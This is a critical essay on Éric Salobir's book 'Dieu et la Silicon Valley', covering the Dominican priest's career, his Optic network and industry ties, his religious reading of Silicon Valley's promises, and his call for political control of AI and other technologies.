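# Éric Salobir's "Dieu et la Silicon Valley" (2020): its argument and its reception

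## What is the book, and from what position does its author write?

*Dieu et la Silicon Valley* ("God and Silicon Valley") is a French book about the technology industry by Éric Salobir, a Catholic priest of the Dominican order, with the collaboration of Sven Ortoli. The Paris publisher Buchet-Chastel released it in March 2020, just before France's first Covid-19 lockdown. Salobir admires much of what Silicon Valley makes, but he thinks the place lacks a sense of the sacred, meaning roughly what a society treats as priceless. He wants citizens to bring technology back under political control.

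Salobir writes for people with no technical training and no particular faith. One of his aims is to explain simply what people mean by AI, robots, algorithms, big data and blockchain, a shared record of transactions that is very hard to falsify (p. 16). Above all, he says, the book is a "wake-up call" (p. 17; he uses the English phrase) to readers who have become fatalistic about technology. He observes that few people now believe that progress leads to a better society, yet many still believe that nothing can stop it and that regulating it is pointless. He rejects this fatalism, arguing that no invisible hand guides technology. He describes new technologies as servants and says people become their slaves only by choosing to, as when they hand over information about their habits in exchange for smoother shopping and chatting.

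### The plan and the method

Buchet-Chastel offers an extract of pages 9 to 64, which contains the introduction, four full chapters and the start of a fifth. Gautier Bergeret (2022) provides a detailed guide to the rest of the book in a reading study, also titled *Dieu et la Silicon Valley*, available on the lay Dominicans' French website. Page references after 64 come from Bergeret.

Chapter 1 is about science and faith. Salobir lists churchmen who did important science, among them Roger Bacon, Gregor Mendel and Georges Lemaître, who anticipated the big bang. He also concedes that the Church burned Giordano Bruno and condemned Galileo (pp. 29-31). In chapter 2 he asks what a human being is and finds that none of the usual answers holds, because laughter, language, emotion and the use of tools all turn up in other animals (pp. 36-37). The next two chapters cover California, first the annual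 conference of the software company Salesforce and then the legend that great companies begin in garages. In chapter 5 he compares the history of technology to a lift that has been climbing for two million years. It stops for less and less time at each floor, and nobody thought to install an emergency button (pp. 62-64).

From chapter 7 on, the book covers separate subjects in chapters that Bergeret calls short. The subjects are government by numbers and by algorithms, uploading a human mind to a computer, work, killer robots, digital war, machines that meet the need to be loved, the courts, blockchain, medicine, immortality, the intelligence of AI, the singularity and space.

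Some of these subjects belong to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Salobir introduces the singularity as the feared moment when artificial intelligences become autonomous (p. 11), but writers more often use the term for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence. Bergeret conflates the two ideas when summarising the same page. The distinction matters because a machine can act without supervision and still be stupid. Salobir himself worries about people giving outsized powers to moronic AIs (p. 60).

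Salobir sets out his method at the end of chapter 2, after telling the story of an earlier Dominican friar, Dominique Dubarle. In December 1948 Dubarle wrote an article in *Le Monde* about the new computing machines. He foresaw automatic searches through everything in the world's libraries, but he also feared "governing machines" that would use deliberate injustice to secure the statistical happiness of the masses. Salobir takes Dubarle as his model of a watchman. But because the world of new technology is also full of illusions, fantasies and marketing, he says, a watchman today must first sort "the certain, the probable, the plausible, the unlikely and the impossible" (p. 42).

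According to Bergeret, Salobir applies this sorting to each technology from chapter 7 onwards, then derives things to do, or at least lines of thought to pursue. This is a sensible method for a book about an industry that relies partly on promises. Its strictness depends on how he distinguishes the probable from the plausible, and he gives no rule for that on page 42.

### From banking to the Dominicans

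Salobir was born in 1970 and studied at ISC Paris, a business school. He then worked in the trade section of the French embassy in Prague and in investment banking at Crédit Lyonnais, according to AI for Good's *Commissioner — Father Eric Salobir*, a biography from a United Nations programme. In the book he devotes one sentence to the bank, saying that he spent three years optimising the accounts of large clients, found it fascinating and does not disown it (p. 27). He was less contented in a podcast interview, Purpose Nation's *Father Eric Salobir, O.P.*, where he recalled working on mergers and acquisitions all day to pay for the scouting and prayer groups that mattered to him. He told the interviewer that he has never really left business, "but just now I do business for Jesus".

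Salobir joined the Dominicans in 2000 by most accounts, though the biographical box in Louis Rossier's interview *L'humain au cœur de la numérisation* (2021), for the Swiss newspaper *La Liberté*, dates his entry into the novitiate to 1999. The order dates from the thirteenth century and exists for preaching and study. Salobir worked mostly in its media activities. He became editor-in-chief of a Christian radio station, ROC FM, while still a student. In 2002 he set up an online Lent retreat in Lille with a video sermon every Sunday, and later he ran the web output of *Le Jour du Seigneur*, the Catholic programme on the television channel France 2. From 2012, Bergeret writes, he was in charge of media and technology at the order's headquarters in Rome.

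### Optic and the Human Technology Foundation

That same year the Dominicans inspired the creation of Optic, a network on the ethics of new technologies, which Salobir was coordinating when he wrote the book (pp. 26, 39). The International Dominican Foundation's *Order of Preachers for Technology, Informatics & Communication* gives the network's full name in its title. Optic brings together engineers, executives, officials, academics and clergy for research and discussion. Rebecca Heilweil's *Fortune* article *Deliver Us From A.I.?* (2019) described private meetings of up to three days whose participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who was there. Optic was also working with insurers and regulators on the risk that, as AI makes illness easier to predict, insurers will charge more to people likely to fall ill.

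Salobir's favourite example is a 36-hour programming contest (a hackathon) that Optic held at the Vatican in early 2018 (p. 40). One team proposed using facial recognition to reunite scattered refugee families. The pope's specialist on refugees pointed out that persecutors could use the same tool to find their victims. The jury much preferred a program that would turn migrants' odd jobs into a financial record they could show to landlords. The contest is a fair sample of Optic's method, which is to start from a real need, let technologists propose a solution, and have someone in the room who knows how it could go wrong.

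Sources disagree about who controls Optic. Salobir says it is independent of the Vatican (p. 40), which leaves open its relation to his order. Crux's *Church's Silicon Valley envoy says questions, not answers, key* (2018) described it as founded by the Dominicans under the Holy See's patronage but now acting independently under a diverse group of lay people. Partnership on AI's *OPTIC Technology Network*, an undated partner profile, also calls it independent, while listing the Master of the Dominican order among its board members. But the Order of Preachers (the Dominicans) calls Optic "a project directly overseen by the Master of the Order" in *The OPTIC network offers a kit of activities to raise awareness*, and the Dominicans of Canada's *OPTIC, preaching at the digital frontier* (2024) uses nearly the same words.

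Salobir is also president of the Human Technology Foundation, which advises companies and governments on the ethics of digital technology. Bergeret and Rossier date it to 2012, as does the Council for Inclusive Capitalism's *Human Technology Foundation*, a profile in the foundation's own words. According to AI for Good, Salobir founded Optic in 2012 and the foundation, as an independent body, in 2016. The later date fits better with other evidence that the two organisations are separate. Rossier introduced Salobir as the foundation's director in October 2021, and five months later Salobir signed an agreement with a pontifical university in Rome as head of Optic, as reported in the Order of Preachers' *"Memorandum of Understanding" signed between OPTIC Technology and The Angelicum*. Most likely, Optic is a Dominican project and the foundation is a separate body, both led by Salobir. The date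 in the foundation's profile is probably that of Optic's founding.

### What Salobir declares

Salobir introduces himself as a priest, a Dominican and a bit too much of a geek (p. 18). He says he owes readers an account of his own intentions because he means to look for the intentions behind other people's code. He borrows a question that students put to speakers in 1968: where are you speaking from, comrade? He answers that he speaks "first and always" from his faith (p. 24). He adds that he represents only himself and is not trying to convert the engineers he meets or his readers (pp. 18-19).

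Both assurances need a little qualification. Salobir writes that most of the book's convictions took shape in conversations with members of Optic, and that he uses the first person because his publisher persuaded him to (pp. 25-26). The views he presents as his own are therefore partly the group's. As for conversion, the Dominicans of Canada call Optic's work a way of preaching at a digital frontier. Salobir would probably see no contradiction, since for him preaching begins with listening to the world (p. 28). He also told Purpose Nation that Optic welcomes people of any belief but defines the human being in Christian terms. Readers can expect something similar from the book, which does not ask them to believe in God but takes its idea of the human being from people who do.

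### His ties to the industry

Salobir's list of his biases (p. 24) includes his faith, his fondness for technology, his think tank and his love of science fiction. It omits money and friendship, though he is open about the friendships elsewhere in the book. He dedicates it to a Brother Bruno and then to four "mentors and accomplices": Prince Nikolaus of Liechtenstein, Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey, and Carlo d'Asaro Biondo, a senior Google executive in Europe. He says he owes his path to Hoffman more than to anyone else (p. 59). He attended the Salesforce conference at the invitation of its founder, Marc Benioff (p. 48), whom he also advises, according to Bergeret.

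Several of these men had a formal role in Optic. In *Frère Eric Salobir, le prêtre qui connecte le pape à la Silicon Valley*, a profile published in *Le Monde* on 9 July 2018, Sandrine Cassini (2018) reported that the prince chaired the foundation behind Optic and that Hoffman and d'Asaro Biondo sat on its board. The website Pièces et main d'œuvre carries a copy. The names of Optic's donors were not public. Salobir explained that he did not want people to think that private interests steered the research, and that donors were helping in a personal capacity. This defence is odd because secrecy may spare Optic some suspicion, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the suspicion is justified. Some corporate support was public. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce backed the Vatican hackathon, and Salesforce alone sent ten mentors.

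None of this shows that a donor influenced the text, but it does affect how one reads certain pages. On page 59, for instance, Salobir quotes Hoffman and Joichi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, as authorities to persuade French readers that technology needs politics and wisdom. Partnership on AI lists both men as members of Optic's board. On that page, Salobir acknowledges his personal debt to Hoffman but does not mention the board.

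Cassini noted that Salobir, against the mood of the time, did not condemn the technology giants, and quoted him as saying "I refuse to demonise anyone." In his view, people do harm because their vision of technology is incomplete, not because they intend to. She then asked whether he had become too close to his billionaire friends, and ended her discussion of the question with Frédéric Louzeau, a priest and research director at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris who had worked with Optic. Louzeau found Salobir's optimism interesting but said that it "deserves to be questioned". The article appeared twenty months before the book, so Louzeau was commenting on Salobir himself, not on the book.

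Still, one can put Louzeau's question to the book. Salobir acknowledges the Valley's failures. In chapter 4 he reports that 28% of households in Santa Clara County earn less than they need to get by without help, a threshold of $107,000 for a couple with two children. He quotes the Stanford professor Fred Turner, who says the region proves that start-up culture has done nothing to heal economic and racial divisions (p. 58). Salobir then says this criticism needs tempering because the big companies differ a good deal from one another, the Valley also has non-profits such as the Mozilla foundation, some firms do not count their employees' holidays, and many give to charity (pp. 58-59). These points may all be true, but they do little to answer Turner's criticism.

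## What does the book find religious in Silicon Valley, and why does it reject the promises?

In his introduction, Salobir defines Silicon Valley in three ways: as a metaphor for new technology and the wild money of the internet economy; as a fantasy of eternal youth, omniscience and the conquest of the stars; and as an ideology of disruption and permanent creation (p. 11). The religious element is mostly in the fantasy. Eternal life and omniscience are traditionally attributes of gods, and Salobir calls immortality a privilege reserved for the divine (p. 37). The conquest of the stars is part of a wider hope that invention will save humanity from whatever threatens it.

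### A conference, a garage and a Sumerian king

The most detailed evidence comes from Dreamforce, the San Francisco conference held by Salesforce, a company that rents out software for managing customers. Salobir calls it a high mass (pp. 43-50). Among 170,000 guests he meets Buddhist monks from the Périgord, employees dressed as giant soft toys and the members of Metallica. Visitors can meditate with a monk, pin a kind note to a gratitude tree, or put their heads inside a hollow figure of Albert Einstein to talk to the company's AI. In the main speech, Benioff spreads his arms as if to embrace the audience and announces that the future of capitalism is "inclusive", which Salobir finds almost prophetic.

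This is fun to read but proves less than it seems to. In French, *grand-messe* is a stock expression for any big regular gathering, including a party conference. And the winner of the business-ideas contest that Salobir watched promised to modernise the management of spare car parts, which is a practical aim rather than a religious one like eternal life.

The comparison with prophets is more useful, because Salobir turns it against the company. He says biblical prophets denounced the present rather than foretelling the future, as Amos did when he attacked the luxury of Samaria. A chief executive can hardly tell customers that his product improves only the share price (p. 49). Salobir thinks today's prophets are whistleblowers. He is less impressed by former Facebook executives such as Sean Parker, who regretted the addictive effects of social networks after making a fortune from them.

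Salobir discusses the garage legend under the heading "He was born in a garage", which echoes a French Christmas carol. He calls the garage the sacred place where the holy idea was born, and says its resemblance to a humble sheepfold is no accident (pp. 53-55). He acknowledges that Hewlett-Packard started in a Palo Alto garage in 1939, but cites research by Pino Audia and Chris Rider at Berkeley showing that poor, solitary inventors are the exception. Apple's founders had already worked for Atari and Hewlett-Packard. He thinks the Valley succeeded because physicists, programmers, investors, designers and science-fiction writers gathered there over several decades, alongside the heirs of the 1960s communes (p. 56).

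His list leaves out the army. *Silicon Valley*, a sociological case study by García-Magariño and Blanco García (2021), describes a 1930s project that brought scientists, investors and industry together around Stanford, partly to serve a growing army and arms industry. The government invested heavily. The garage legend therefore omits public money as well as the founders' earlier careers.

The third example is Gilgamesh, the legendary king of Uruk. When his friend Enkidu dies, Gilgamesh panics at the thought of his own death and goes looking for the secret of immortality. He gets only a plant that prolongs life, and loses it at once (p. 13). Salobir says that Nectome, SENS, Ambrosia and Human Longevity Inc have taken up his search (p. 14), though he does not explain there what any of them does. The comparison shows that the wish to escape death is very old, but not that it is religious, since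 people can dread death without worshipping anything.

These examples reveal little about what people in the Valley believe. The sociologist Stef Aupers asked some of them in 2001, during four months of fieldwork that he recalls in The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026). He conducted about 40 interviews with people working on computing, virtual reality and AI. A programmer who called himself Reason told him, "I will become a god!", and said that anyone else who wanted to could become one too. This is much stronger evidence for Salobir's reading than a gratitude tree. But the interviews are 25 years old, and Aupers concedes that the evidence for a religion of technology is still too anecdotal.

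### Do the entrepreneurs mean it?

Salobir writes that Silicon Valley's investors and founders look you in the eye and say they intend to save the world, or at least improve it, and that "often, they believe it" (p. 14). He describes the Valley's billionaires as neither vampires nor choirboys. In his experience, they generally want a fairer society and give away money in proportion to their fortunes, though they could choose not to (pp. 51-52). He also acknowledges that grand announcements help founders attract the press and raise funds (p. 54).

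García-Magariño and Blanco García are much harsher, concluding that noble public talk conceals the real intention of getting rich. But they offer no testimony from entrepreneurs, and soon afterwards they say they do not aim to judge whether the talk is a mask. Salobir has at least met the people concerned, although some are his friends and backers. Both accounts may be partly right, since a founder can want both a fortune and a better world. Sincerity matters here because a person who sells immortality without believing in it is not acting out of faith.

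### Immortality and the finitude argument

Salobir gave a compact version of his reply to the promise of immortality in his October 2021 interview with Rossier. Finitude, the condition of being limited, incomplete and mortal, is in his view the source of our humanity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings are incomplete, and their mortality is part of this.
2. Incompleteness moves people to act, and turns them towards others and towards God. A complete person would need nobody.
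3. Meeting other people makes us human, and the more they differ from us, the more it does so.
4. Technological immortality would make people complete.
5. So technological immortality would take away what makes us human.

Salobir's argument depends on the fourth premise, which he does not state and which is the weakest of the four. A woman of 300 who had not aged since she was 30 would still get hungry, forget things and be limited to one place at a time. She would still need other people to grow her food, teach her what she did not know and keep her company, and she would have had more time than most people to be lonely.

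The sociologist Calheiros (2019) explains in *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes* that transhumanists use "amortality" to mean a radical extension of healthy life, which an accident could still end. An amortal person therefore remains finite in almost every sense that matters to Salobir.

Perhaps the woman would put things off, because she had no deadline. This is the best argument for linking mortality to action, but it gives no reason to expect her to turn away from other people.

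To support his second premise, Salobir cites the Catholic writer Charles Péguy, who held that grace can do nothing for "honest people" with no gap in their armour and no wound. The remark is shrewd about self-satisfaction, but self-satisfied people die like everyone else. Mortality evidently does not cure self-satisfaction, and Salobir offers no reason to think that a longer life would cause it.

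Christian teaching also raises a difficulty. Christians traditionally teach that God lacks nothing and yet creates and loves other beings, and they hope for eternal life without expecting it to make them less human. Salobir could answer that God is not a human being, and that believers receive eternal life as a gift and share it with others, whereas transhumanists want to produce it for themselves. This answer seems reasonable, but it means that his real objection is to self-sufficiency rather than to the absence of death.

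Some transhumanists do want something closer to completeness. Calheiros cites Max More, one of the movement's founders, who in a 1999 "letter to Mother Nature" proposed to end ageing and death, extend the senses, memory and intelligence, and control irrational emotions. Others hope to become their own gods. The fourth premise is stronger against them, but Calheiros also finds it paradoxical that such fierce individualists imagine merging with machines and, in some versions, uploading every mind into a single global consciousness. She reads this as a wish to join the whole by losing one's individuality.

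People who wish to merge minds still want others. But they would lose the difference between themselves and others, which Salobir values in his third premise. If all minds merged, there would be nobody else to meet. His argument therefore works better against merging minds than against a very long life.

He also gave Rossier an argument that does not depend on finitude. During the pandemic, he said, people returned to seeking basic health for everyone rather than extreme longevity for a chosen few, because a virus circulating in one country could mutate and endanger the rest. Readers of any faith or none can accept this as a point about priorities, though it would be much weaker if longevity treatments became cheap.

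### Omniscience

Salobir answers the second promise in half a page. He describes the internet as a great bazaar that contains all the world's knowledge and says it knows more about each of us than our parents do, or than we do ourselves, including what we buy, read and eat (p. 12). He then reverses the claim, writing, "In reality, it knows nothing." He says it is not a god, even a silicon one, and does not care what he ate or whom he met.

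He does not define knowing, but he seems to mean both that storing facts is different from understanding them and that a god who knew us would also care about us. The first idea is less convincing now than it was in 2020, because chatbots that can explain and discuss what they retrieve look much less like a store of records than the web did then. The second does not depend on how capable machines become.

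Neither idea removes the danger. The insurance risk that Optic was working on, for instance, does not depend on whether any computer understands illness. Salobir partly recognizes this when he calls the web far more worrying and exciting than a god that tracks our meals, because it changes how people communicate, think and even love. He has shown, at most, that the web is not divine, and it can still be powerful without being so.

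### Salvation

The book's boldest version of the third promise comes from Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, who told a conference in 2010 that technology was an extraordinary alternative to politics (p. 57). Google's founders made the milder promise that staff at their Moonshot Factory laboratory would work on humanity's biggest problems. Salobir asks who could complain about that, then calls the belief that technology will save the world "at the very least limited" (p. 52).

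In the introduction, Salobir writes more bluntly that no promise, Earth summit, refuge on Mars or "new technology" will rescue us unless we face the crisis of civilisation, and that to face it we must ask what is sacred to us (pp. 21-22). Later he mocks the idea of dumping the blue planet once it has turned grey. Some passengers in his imaginary lift point out that prophecies, like promises, bind only those who listen to them (p. 64).

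Salobir expects the digital revolution to contribute much more to our rescue than to our shipwreck, provided that people do not simply submit to it (p. 16). He claims only that technology is not enough. That limited claim is hard to dispute, since people must still decide, for example, who should receive a new vaccine first.

Salobir is less clear about what he means by the crisis. On page 19 he says that an imbalance between private and collective forms of the sacred is central to it. Two pages later he connects it with the damage people are doing to the planet. If the crisis is a lack of shared commitments, no machine can cure it, but if it is climate change, machines might do a great deal. One would have to look at particular technologies to find out how much.

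### The idols

Salobir returns to religious language in later chapters, and Bergeret reports three of his images. The first is that we have passed "from a monotheism of progress to a polytheism of new technologies" (p. 73). People once trusted progress alone to improve everything, but now place their hopes and fears in many separate inventions. Bergeret adds that ancient peoples had good and bad gods and thought themselves the playthings of both, and that people who treat technologies the same way put themselves in the same position.

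The second image is the golden calf (p. 82), the idol that the Israelites in the Bible make from their own jewellery and worship while Moses is away. Bergeret reads this as a lesson about intellectual laziness, because an idol spares people from having to think for themselves. The third image is a machine that people build as a god and then obey, giving up both their decisions and their responsibility (p. 263).

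An idol, in this sense, is something that people make and then treat as their master. The accusation of idolatry applies to users as much as to inventors, and it can be true even if nobody has founded a religion. Laziness is part of the explanation, but people also seem to make idols out of awe at things they do not understand. The programmers whom Aupers interviewed for The Immanent Frame were experts, yet some of them felt that complex software had "a spirit of its own" because they could not predict what it would do. A software designer in Sunnyvale told him that people would one day bargain with AIs as their ancestors had bargained with spirits, which fits the image of polytheism well.

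### Are similar promises enough to make a religion?

The idea that people worship technology is much older than Salobir's book. The anthropologist Obadia (2024), in *La technologie, nouvel horizon du sacré ?*, quotes the French essayist Jacques Ellul, who argued in 1954 that people cannot live without the sacred and so transfer it to technology, which destroyed what they used to hold sacred. Obadia distinguishes "religion and technology", where two separate things influence each other, as when a church streams its services, from "religion of technology", where technology resembles religion. He takes the resemblance seriously but classes it as a metaphor. Most of what Salobir describes is "religion of technology".

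How much the metaphor explains depends on how religion is defined. García-Magariño and Blanco García use a functional definition, under which anything that functions as a religion can be studied as one. In their comparison, technology parks are the temples, rich young founders the priests, universities the seminaries, and Google and Facebook the churches. The theology is the belief that algorithms will interpret limitless data, recommend better decisions and so make people happier. They say they use the comparison as an aid to discovery and do not mean that an organised religion exists. That caution is wise, because a definition this loose would probably allow a similar list of parallels for professional football.

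Calheiros focuses on transhumanists and calls it reductive to describe their movement as a religion of technology. She says they disagree about whether they belong to one and do not draw on the spiritual content of other religions. She prefers the sociologist Georg Simmel's idea of religiosity, a trusting attitude towards something higher that mixes humility with exaltation. People can direct it at God, art, their country or science. On this view, a transhumanist can be religious in temperament without having a religion.

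Her second reason is hard to reconcile with her own evidence. She argues that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's account of the singularity draws heavily on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who thought that evolution was heading towards a final, divine state. Both men describe history as advancing in stages until minds join in something greater than any individual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes Teilhard's influence on transhumanism, as Calheiros acknowledges. If she is right, though, Salobir and the people he criticises share an influence, because he opens his book with a quotation from Teilhard (p. 9) and names himself as one of his readers (p. 23).

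In *Le désir technologique de Dieu*, the philosopher Musso (2020) also finds religious language everywhere in talk about technology. He describes Silicon Valley's outlook as a "technical-mystical ideology" inherited from cybernetics (the post-war science of control and communication) and revived by New Age spirituality. But he argues that technology cannot create symbols or found institutions by itself, although the companies that use it can found institutions. This helps explain Salobir's examples, since a company staged Dreamforce, and founders looking for money have good reason to repeat the story of the garage.

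Similar promises are therefore not enough to make Silicon Valley a religion. Doctors promise to postpone death and revolutionaries promise to save the world, but few people would call medicine or revolution a religion for that reason alone. The usual tests also include worship, shared rites and rules for living. Aupers objects that these tests may be out of date, and he can point to some literal cases, such as the organisation that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2017 to worship AI. That organisation would count as religious on almost any definition, though a conference about customer software would not. Salobir can concede this because his three replies require only that people expect too much from Silicon Valley, not that it be a religion.

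### If the Valley is so religious, what is missing?

Salobir seems to contradict himself when he finds religious hopes all over Silicon Valley but says it lacks a sense of the sacred (p. 11). He thinks modern societies still have some sense of the sacred. He compares the sacred to the nitrogen in air, which seems inert but keeps the oxygen from reaching explosive levels, and says people can no more think with pure reason than breathe pure oxygen (p. 19).

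Salobir distinguishes two forms of the sacred. The private form is a moment of grace that a person recognises but cannot explain. His examples include the Milky Way, a lake at dawn and an overhead kick by Cristiano Ronaldo against Juventus (p. 20). The shared form consists of what a whole society refuses to put a price on, such as freedom of thought or the equality of all human beings. Salobir believes the private form now far outweighs the shared one, and he feels this imbalance strongly in Silicon Valley. Bergeret illustrates the private form with wellness, mindfulness and an Americanised taste for Asian spirituality, all of which would fit in at Dreamforce. García-Magariño and Blanco García also find the Valley's present outlook quite individualistic, and connect it with American Protestantism.

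This removes the contradiction, but some of Salobir's own evidence does not fit, because the people he describes seem to share some commitments. At Dreamforce he saw posters about social problems everywhere, and more than 20,000 people taking part in a game to raise a million dollars for charity. Benioff was leading a campaign to tax large companies, including his own, to house San Francisco's 7,500 homeless people (pp. 47-48).

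The third part of Salobir's definition of Silicon Valley, the ideology of disruption, may be a better explanation. People can share a hope for immortality, and even raise money for the poor together, without agreeing that anything must be left alone. People who believe in permanent disruption will find it hard to exempt anything from it, and for Salobir the sacred is what a society exempts.

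## What does the book want instead, for human beings and for the control of AI?

People need some idea of what they are protecting to decide what to exempt from disruption, and Salobir thinks they have lost that idea. His preamble quotes the novelist André Malraux, who said in 1955 that the trouble with the machine age was less the loss of its gods than the loss of any deep notion of man (p. 10). Salobir then recalls the philosopher Diogenes, who walked around Athens in daylight with a lantern, looking for a human being.

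### Neither angel, nor beast, nor machine

Salobir takes the title of chapter 2 from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and Christian writer, and adds "nor machine". Pascal warned people not to think themselves equal to the animals or to the angels, and said that whoever tries to play the angel ends up playing the beast (pp. 37-38). Pascal thought people are great because they know they are wretched (p. 32). The modern angel would be the ageless, all-knowing being that some transhumanists hope to become. The machine is a newer temptation, since people may start to think of themselves as robots like any other (p. 37).

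This is mostly an account of what human beings are not. Salobir believes something separates them from other mammals and asks what it is, but does not answer on that page. He says people will not find their place without making room for the spiritual (p. 32), which is of little use to an unbeliever.

Salobir is more persuasive about why the question matters. He says that every society has implicit definitions of the human being and that these have tangible effects (p. 36). One of his stories illustrates this, although he tells it to make a point about animal emotions. The philosopher Nicolas Malebranche believed his dog was a machine without feelings, so he thought he was free to beat it (p. 37). People who saw one another as machines might also feel free to mistreat each other.

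Salobir comes closer to a positive account at the end of chapter 4, where he turns to freedom. He retells Augustine's story of stealing a huge quantity of pears with his friends when he was 16 and throwing them to the pigs. Augustine said that their only pleasure was in doing something forbidden, and he took such pointless wrongdoing as proof that we have free will. Salobir agrees and concludes that nothing is predetermined, so everything can change (p. 60).

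The theft is weak proof of free will, because a determinist would say that the other boys' company caused it, and Augustine admits in the *Confessions* that he would not have done it alone. But Salobir's politics does not depend on such proof, only on the more modest claim that different decisions by governments, companies and users would produce different technologies, which most determinists would accept.

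The story is also hard to reconcile with his view of the industry. In 2018 he told *Le Monde* that people do harm because their vision of technology is incomplete. But if everyone sometimes does wrong for the pleasure of it, as he says on page 60, a more complete vision will not always stop them.

### What has no price

Salobir describes the shared form of the sacred, in religious language, as whatever a society needs in order not to lose its soul (p. 21). He includes freedom of thought, equality, the freedom to caricature, the fight against slavery and segregation, and respect for nature (pp. 20-21). He also cites the anthropologist René Girard, who saw the sacred as a means people found to neutralise violence.

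This sacred concerns life on earth, not the afterlife (p. 22). Salobir grants that Christians and Muslims have some idea of what awaits them after death, but says that in the meantime they share the Earth with atheists. He argues that human beings now know they are all aboard one fragile vessel, and can therefore say "we" for the first time in history (p. 21).

This definition is too broad, because a society can treat bad things as priceless, as some have treated racial purity or a leader's honour. Salobir's examples are attractive because they are good, but the definition does not explain what makes them good. It also does not help when two priceless things conflict, such as the freedom to caricature and a minority's claim to equal respect.

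The claim that equality is priceless is more useful as a warning about optimisation. A computer that maximises a total must give everything a weight, and it will sacrifice any one thing for a large enough gain in another. Treating equality as priceless makes it a limit that no gain elsewhere can override. Salobir does not use these terms, but the idea helps to explain why he admires Dominique Dubarle, the Dominican who wrote about governing machines.

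In the title of a 1948 article, Dubarle asked whether the mechanical manipulation of human reactions would one day create "the best of worlds", also the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He was following the work of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought any lucid person would find the world run by his governing machines, with its deliberate injustice, worse than hell (p. 42). Such a machine might commit this injustice even when working perfectly. If happiness is measured as a total, sacrificing a few people can raise it, and nothing in that measure prevents the sacrifice unless someone has ruled out trading those people for a higher total.

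### From advice to authority

Dubarle feared machines that govern, and Salobir adds that machines installed only to advise can end up governing. He calls the AI systems used in national economic statistics a "factory of irresponsibility" once officials treat them as absolute references rather than decision aids (p. 131). He also speaks of "chains of truth" (p. 82), which Bergeret describes as the experts, rapporteurs, journalists and politicians between a local situation and those who decide about it in Paris or Brussels. Bergeret explains that as these chains lengthen, each link relies on more condensed figures. AI can turn the figures into criteria and the criteria into actions, so officials are tempted to hand over their authority.

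Salobir sees the same danger in the courts and in war (pp. 131, 171). In war, vocabulary helps to hide it, because soldiers say they "engage a target" rather than kill people (pp. 128, 142).

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with chest pain. A program rates her risk as low and recommends sending her home. The doctor is uneasy about her but cannot say why. If he follows the program and she dies, he can point to the recommendation, but if he keeps her in and nothing is wrong, he has to explain why he wasted a bed. He may therefore follow the program even when he trusts his own judgement more. After a few hundred such cases, the program's recommendations determine who stays, even though everyone still calls it an aid.

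Salobir had this situation in mind when he asked Rossier who would dare to oppose an algorithm's recommendation. He added that people cherish their freedom but also like to be guided. Writing on medical ethics, Santiago and Le Coz describe the same problem in *Confiance excessive dans les chatbots génératifs, l'indépendance du médecin est-elle en péril*. They accept that nobody can use AI without some trust, but call a doctor's trust excessive when it replaces all critical reflection.

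French law does not excuse the doctor, however. Beroujon (2026), in *Usage de l'intelligence artificielle par le médecin*, finds that AI has so far not revolutionized the law. Because contracts bind only those who make them, the doctor still answers to the patient for a defective AI. Here the "factory" does not produce legal irresponsibility, but it may produce something worse, a doctor who is liable for decisions he no longer really makes. Liability might make him check the program more carefully, but it might also make him defer to it, since a mistake is easier to defend when a respected system made it too.

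Salobir's question also makes opposition sound braver and better than it may be. If the program misses fewer heart attacks than doctors, more patients will die when a doctor often overrules it. The important questions are whether he can tell when to overrule it and whether he has to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing.

In the same interview, Salobir argued that using our freedom in small decisions prepares us for large ones. He noted that AI already makes many decisions with no moral consequences, such as regulating metro trains and adjusting the lighting or music at home to suit our habits. These are poor examples, because passengers never regulated the metro and choosing music is unlikely to help anyone contradict a diagnosis. But the principle is right when the small decisions are part of the same work as the large ones. A doctor who has stopped forming his own view of easy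 cases will have little basis for disagreeing with the program in a hard one.

### Can a mere tool change its user?

In the introduction, Salobir calls new technologies tools that are neither kind nor unkind, and that serve us unless we choose to be their slaves (p. 17). Earlier, he says of the web, "It changes me in depth" (p. 12). He goes further in chapter 5, with the image of a lift that carries you along even if you refuse to take it (p. 61).

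A technology can be a tool, in the sense that it has no will of its own, and still change the person who uses it. Writing, which Salobir discussed with Rossier, is an example. He said that members of oral cultures probably had better memories than we do, and that Socrates feared writing would kill thought and dialogue.

AIs are not neutral either. Salobir promises to examine the intentions behind the lines of code (p. 24), and later treats AIs as black boxes whose decisions reflect their designers' values (pp. 196, 200). That makes an AI an odd sort of servant, because someone other than the person it serves has chosen its character.

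This weakens his talk of voluntary servitude. If the web alters our habits and desires, it has already influenced the person who decides whether to submit to it. And many people have no real choice, because their bank, school or employer has moved online. Someone who dislikes the lift cannot stop it alone. At most, the passengers might control it together, and Salobir says people can control it only from inside (p. 61). His case for politics is therefore better than his case for individual vigilance.

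### The practical demands

Salobir wants politics, "in the strong sense of the term", at the heart of technology (p. 17), and he rejects both a libertarian Californian utopia and a Chinese dystopia (pp. 17-18). He says the French make a disastrous mistake by devaluing politics just when technology urgently needs it (p. 59). He is answering people like Louis Rossetto, the founder of *Wired* magazine, who called politics an error and told readers to change the world directly (p. 57).

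Salobir's best reason for disagreeing with Rossetto, from chapter 3, is that citizens live with the results of companies' research choices without having had a say in them. Apple and Amazon had each passed a stock-market value of 1,000 billion dollars, which he compares to the GDP of Mexico or the Netherlands. The comparison is loose, because GDP measures a year's output and market value does not, but his point is about research budgets. Spending on balloons that carry the internet to remote places has different effects from spending on glasses that let showroom visitors see a car change colour, or on growing organs for human patients inside pigs (p. 50). Executives choose among such projects based on markets, geopolitics, customer demand and some intuition, and they occasionally gamble.

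The role of politics in this is less clear. On pages 17-18 and 59 Salobir names no institution that could refuse a project or redirect the money. He was more specific with Rossier in 2021, when he praised the European Commission's work on personal data and social networks. He also said that Europe needed more technology companies of its own, because legislation is not enough to make people act well, just as the rules of a sport can make it safer without making the players fair. He thought that the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations had already supplied plenty of principles, and that the difficulty lay in applying them.

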